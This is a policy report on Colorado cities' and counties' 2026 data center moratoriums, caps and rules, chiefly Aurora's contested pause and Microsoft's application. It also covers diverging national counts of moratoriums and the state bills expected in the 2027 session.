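Longmont's council capped data centers' electricity use at 5 percent of the regional grid, or 100 MW, instead of pausing them. The cap is aimed at hyperscale projects and would allow all three CoreSite buildings, while Broomfield's 10 MW threshold would have stopped even the first.

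Lochbuie, a small town northeast of Denver, has the state's longest pause, at five years. Its mayor argues in Jeffrey (2026), *My Town Passed a Data Center Moratorium. Yours Can, Too*, that a single large data center can use as much water as the whole town. That is a good reason for a small town to refuse one, but a five-year pause is harder to defend in court than Denver's one-year pause. A town that already knows it lacks the water could write that limit into its code instead.

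### Aurora rejects a pause, then adopts one

Aurora, Colorado, Denver's eastern neighbor, had nine data centers in June and five more in development, according to Sentinel Colorado's *Aurora City Council rejects data center moratorium*. (Aurora, Illinois, which adopted data center rules in March, is a different city.) Unlike Denver, Aurora already limited data centers to certain districts, mostly industrial land and areas near the airport. In some mixed-use districts, a data center needed a public hearing and council approval.

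In August, Aurora Councilmember Amy Wiles proposed that the city stop taking data center applications while it wrote stricter rules. The council rejected the proposal 6 to 5, with Mayor Mike Coffman breaking the tie. Denver7's *Aurora City Council rejects six month data center ban* describes the proposal as a six-month moratorium, but Sentinel Colorado reported that it had no end date and that the council had removed a separate six-month plan from the agenda earlier that evening.

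The council instead voted 7 to 4 for a resolution by Councilmember Curtis Gardner that ordered new rules without a pause. It called for a ban on evaporative cooling and for setbacks in some areas, and gave the city manager 35 days to recommend changes. The ban would rule out a new building cooled like CoreSite DE3. Some members who opposed the pause did not want to drive away an industry that the city manager said had brought in more than $24 million in revenue.

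Aurora kept accepting applications while it wrote its rules, the approach that Denver's business groups preferred. In late September, angry residents confronted the council over Trident, a project that Vantage Data Centers had proposed near homes in the northeast of the city. One resident hoped that council members would not be "betrayed by developers and government officials" when they retired, according to Harford (2026), in *Proposed Trident data center proposal in northeast sparks anger among residents*.

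Coffman now wanted a moratorium himself. He called a special meeting in October but canceled it because he did not have the votes (Harford, 2026, *Mayor Coffman cancels special meeting over Aurora data center moratorium, citing votes*). Vantage then asked the city to hold off on the moratorium and the new rules while the company looked for another site.

On October 26, Aurora's council again rejected a data center moratorium. "We needed this moratorium and you all failed us," resident Gary Zimmerman told members (Harford, 2026, *Aurora lawmakers reject data center moratorium amid resident calls of 'shame'*). Another attempt failed in early November, although a ban on tax incentives for data centers advanced at about the same time. Councilmember Alison Coombs pointed out that the council could already vote on every such incentive (Harford, 2026, *Aurora data center tax-incentive ban advances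 amid another failed push*).

Aurora's moratorium finally passed on the evening of November 23 and runs through September 2027 (Harford, 2026, *Aurora City Council passes data center moratorium through September 2027*). Unlike the indefinite pause Coffman had sought in October, this one had an end date. Vantage had since agreed to move Trident, so council members could vote for a pause without appearing to block a particular project.

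By then, Microsoft had applied to build a data center of about 385,000 square feet in the same part of the city, more than twice the size of DE3. It filed in October and revised its plans on November 20. The city began its review on November 23, hours before the vote, according to The Denver Focal's *Microsoft Data Center Application Slips In Hours Before Aurora's Moratorium Vote* (2026). The project is going ahead despite the moratorium, according to Harford's *Microsoft moves forward with data center amid new Aurora moratorium and regulations* (2026).

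Microsoft may not have been trying to apply before the council acted, since it already owned the land and a building of that size takes time to design. But if Wiles's pause had passed in August, it would have blocked the October application. A pause with the terms of Denver's ordinance would probably have stopped the application even if passed in November, because Denver bars city staff from processing applications as well as accepting them.

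### Colorado Springs and other places that want data centers

Colorado Springs, the state's second-largest city, wants to attract data centers, according to *How one city balances its economy and community needs on data centers* (Teale, 2026). It has tried to set conditions before the projects arrive. In August the city issued guidelines that require developers to pay for infrastructure, save water and limit noise, Axios reported. At the time, Project Taurus, a data center near the Garden of the Gods park, was awaiting a final council vote after opponents appealed its preliminary approval.

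Colorado Springs can ask for some of the protections Denver is considering without turning developers away in the meantime. But it has less time than Denver to find out whether its conditions work before the first large project depends on them.

Weld County, north of Denver, changed its zoning code in April to allow data centers below 50 MW in industrial areas outside its towns. Axios reported that the county has since repeatedly ordered Global AI to stop unauthorized construction on a project near Windsor that could become Colorado's largest data center.

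In August, Douglas County, south of Denver, approved a $19 million tax rebate for a data center in Parker, more than twice what CoreSite had sought from Denver. The developer, Flexential, was already building the data center, so the rebate almost certainly did not influence its choice of site. Many residents had learned of the project only a few months earlier, although the town had shown it on an online development map since 2021, according to Complete Colorado's *Local policy patchwork adds to Colorado's data center dilemma*. Some Elyria-Swansea residents also learned late about the data center in their neighborhood, although Denver had followed its procedures.

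### How many places have paused data centers

Published national counts rose from 69 in May to nearly 500 in October. The Gazette took the May figure from a national tracker, and KGTV published the October total from Scripps News. In July, Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) said that at least 100 localities had approved pauses. In August, *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026), from the law firm McGuireWoods, gave a similar figure.

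| Month in 2026 | Count | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| May | 69 | Active moratoriums |
| July | At least 100 | Local moratoriums approved |
| August | More than 100 | Local bans or restrictions |
| October | Nearly 500 | Towns, cities and counties that passed a moratorium or ban |

The counts differ partly because they use different definitions. Logan County has replaced its moratorium with rules, so it belongs in a count of all moratoriums passed but not in a count of active ones. Longmont's cap is a restriction, but not a moratorium or a ban.

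Differences in definition probably do not explain most of the gap. McGuireWoods used a definition at least as broad as the one behind the October count, yet its minimum figure was only about a fifth as high. A more thorough search could account for much of the rest, because national researchers can easily miss a vote in a small town.

Colorado's counts are also hard to compare. In August, Wilson named five cities and towns with pauses. By late November, the Colorado Municipal League had counted at least 18, according to The Denver Focal's *Colorado Lawmakers to Renew Data Center Fight in 2027 Session* (2026). Some, such as Aurora, acted after August, but Wilson may have left out others that had acted earlier. Local pauses clearly became more common during 2026, but the national counts differ too much to show how fast.

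Even by the higher Colorado count, the league knew of moratoriums in only about 7 percent of the 269 municipalities it represents.

### Whether a pause pushes projects to the next town

Opponents of local pauses often argue that developers will build somewhere else. Some residents of Lansing, Michigan, raised this concern before their council passed a 182-day moratorium in July, according to Michigan Public's *Lansing passes 6-month data center moratorium* (2026). The company behind the city's disputed downtown project had already withdrawn it in April.

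Denver is a poor test of the claim because the city knew of no other developer waiting to build when the pause began. Aurora had five projects in development by June, too soon for Denver's May vote to have caused them. Microsoft applied five months after the vote, but there is no sign that it had considered a site in Denver.

Trident is a better example of a project changing sites. If Vantage builds it in a nearby town, Aurora will have pushed a data center elsewhere, though probably more through protests than through a moratorium. Vantage was looking for another site in October, when the council was still voting against a moratorium.

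In Complete Colorado, Kiera Sheehan argues that moratoriums send the industry the wrong message and that Colorado is losing projects to Wyoming, but she does not name a project that left because of a local pause. Developers do have an alternative in Wyoming. The city council in Cheyenne, about 100 miles north of Denver, rejected a 12-month moratorium by 9 to 1 on May 26 (Meadows 2026, *Full Speed Ahead For Cheyenne Data Centers As Council Rejects Moratorium*).

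A city moratorium makes little difference to a company that would choose another state anyway for its taxes or power. Howard Geller, founder of the Southwest Energy Efficiency Project, says large developers tend to go where the subsidies are (Booth, 2026, *What's the status of massive data centers in Colorado?*). Texas expects to give data centers about $1.3 billion in tax breaks this year. It also lets them negotiate their own electricity supply, which Hurlbut (2026), in *A Smarter Way to Bring Data Centers to Colorado*, thinks would keep them there even without the tax breaks.

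Denver's pause is more likely to displace smaller centers that need to be close to customers. A colocation company could build in a suburb and still serve downtown Denver, though Jefferson County, Broomfield and now Aurora have closed some of the nearest alternatives.

If Denver lets its moratorium lapse on May 21, 2027, Aurora's will have about four months left and Broomfield's about eight. Denver would then be accepting applications under its old warehouse category while two neighbors were turning developers away. A gap would be riskier for the city than it would have been in 2026, when most of the surrounding region was still open to data centers.

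### Brookings on what a pause needs

Brookings, a think tank in Washington, argues that a moratorium gives a community time but does not by itself provide oversight of data centers. Projects already under construction continue, and national demand for computing keeps growing. For a pause to be useful, Brookings says, it has to include gathering data, making information public and getting legislators, companies and residents to work together. Otherwise, it expects the protests to continue.

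Estimates of data centers' effects vary widely because companies keep much of their construction and operating data private. Brookings thinks this secrecy also feeds suspicion, and recommends community benefit agreements, audits or regular reports. It also wants states to protect other electricity customers, and warns that long, overly broad bans could harm the digital economy.

Denver meets the third condition better than the first two. Its working group brings together residents, utilities, unions and the industry, but its published plans do not include measuring what existing data centers use or emit. If DE3 opens on schedule and CoreSite agrees to share the data, the council could have the first months of electricity and water readings from DE3 before voting.

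Denver's supporters never presented the pause as a replacement for rules, although Brookings' title suggests a choice between moratoriums and oversight. A city needs some way to stop new applications while it collects evidence. Aurora tried to write rules without a pause, and Microsoft applied in the meantime. Brookings' criticism applies more to a pause that ends with the city no better informed than at the start. That is a real risk for Denver because it took almost five months to name its working group.

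### The proposals for January 2027

Colorado's legislature will take up data centers again when its session opens on January 11. Proposals are likely to range from a moratorium to tax incentives, according to the Colorado Public Radio report *Colorado lawmakers will try again to regulate data centers* (Slevin, 2026).

Governor-elect Phil Weiser, who takes office in January, has promised to make a data center law one of the first measures he signs. He wants it to include protection against higher electricity bills. "The public is demanding it," he said after the election, The Denver Focal reported. His position is stronger than the one outgoing Governor Jared Polis took in 2026.

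Weiser also sees data centers as a source of jobs in Pueblo and northwestern Colorado, where coal plants are due to close. He is open to tax incentives in those communities but does not want to force data centers on towns that object. His approach could help settle the dispute that defeated the 2026 bills, since unions would get construction work while the state limited the tax breaks to a few places. Union members who want to work in Denver would benefit less.

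Representative Junie Joseph, a Boulder Democrat, is drafting a moratorium on new hyperscale data centers that would last until the state adopts comprehensive rules. In July, the Colorado Coalition for a Livable Climate called for a similar pause in its *CCLC Hyperscale Data Center Policy Goals* (2026) and urged every local government to adopt its own until then.

Weiser may not support Joseph's bill. Axios reported in August that he opposed a statewide ban, and a moratorium with no fixed end could become a ban if legislators again failed to agree on rules. Maine's governor vetoed a statewide pause in 2026 because it made no exception for a project with strong local support. Weiser could raise the same objection if Pueblo wanted a data center.

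Senator Cathy Kipp and Representative Kyle Brown are preparing a new version of their failed bill, starting from the compromise they wrote in the bill's last days. They have kept talking to unions, developers and technology companies, and have been in touch with Weiser's team, but have not said what it will contain. Kipp expects little support for tax breaks. She also expects a rival bill that offers them, although Alex Valdez, who sponsored the last one, will not return because of term limits.

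### How a state law could change Denver's options

Brown told Wilson that local moratoriums show the need for "some kind of floor from the state". A floor sets minimum standards and lets cities go further, while a ceiling limits what cities can require. If the state set a floor of Tier 4 generators, for example, Denver could no longer approve a new data center with Tier 2 engines like DE3's, but it could still require generators cleaner than Tier 4.

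If a state data center law did not address local rules, courts could end up deciding whether it overrides them, as happened with Fort Collins's moratorium on hydraulic fracturing. In 2019, the legislature changed the oil and gas law to let local governments adopt stricter rules than the state's. Including a similar provision in a data center law from the start could avoid such lawsuits.

None of the proposals reported so far would take away Denver's power over zoning. Local governments objected to the last compromise, so the sponsors have good reason to leave that power alone. Bev Stables, a lobbyist for the Colorado Municipal League, suggested that legislators could instead have state officials give cities a framework for their own regulations.

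State officials can also put pressure on local governments without passing a law. In Hood County, Texas, commissioners rejected a moratorium after a state senator threatened legal action and said the county had no authority to adopt one, according to Fitzgerald (2026). Denver is much less exposed to this kind of threat because Colorado's home-rule cities have broad zoning power, while Texas counties have very little.

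The state could help Denver most with electricity by directing the PUC to make large customers pay the full cost of the power lines and plants they need. It could also require every data center operator to report energy and water use in the same format, so that Denver could compare its data centers with others.

How much any law helps will depend on the size of data center it covers. New York's legislature passed a one-year pause on state permits for data centers above 20 MW, according to the North Dakota Legislature's compilation of other states' measures. The governor's later order applied to those of 50 MW or more, Brookings reported. DE3, at an estimated 20 to 23 MW, would probably fall under the first but not the second. A law limited to hyperscale centers would leave the city to regulate most projects in Denver.

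A regular session can last up to 120 days, so the 2027 legislative session must end by May 10, which is 11 days before Denver's moratorium expires. The working group may have to finish its recommendations before it knows what the state will require. That gives the council another reason to extend the moratorium, so that it can adjust the city's rules to any new state law before developers begin to apply.
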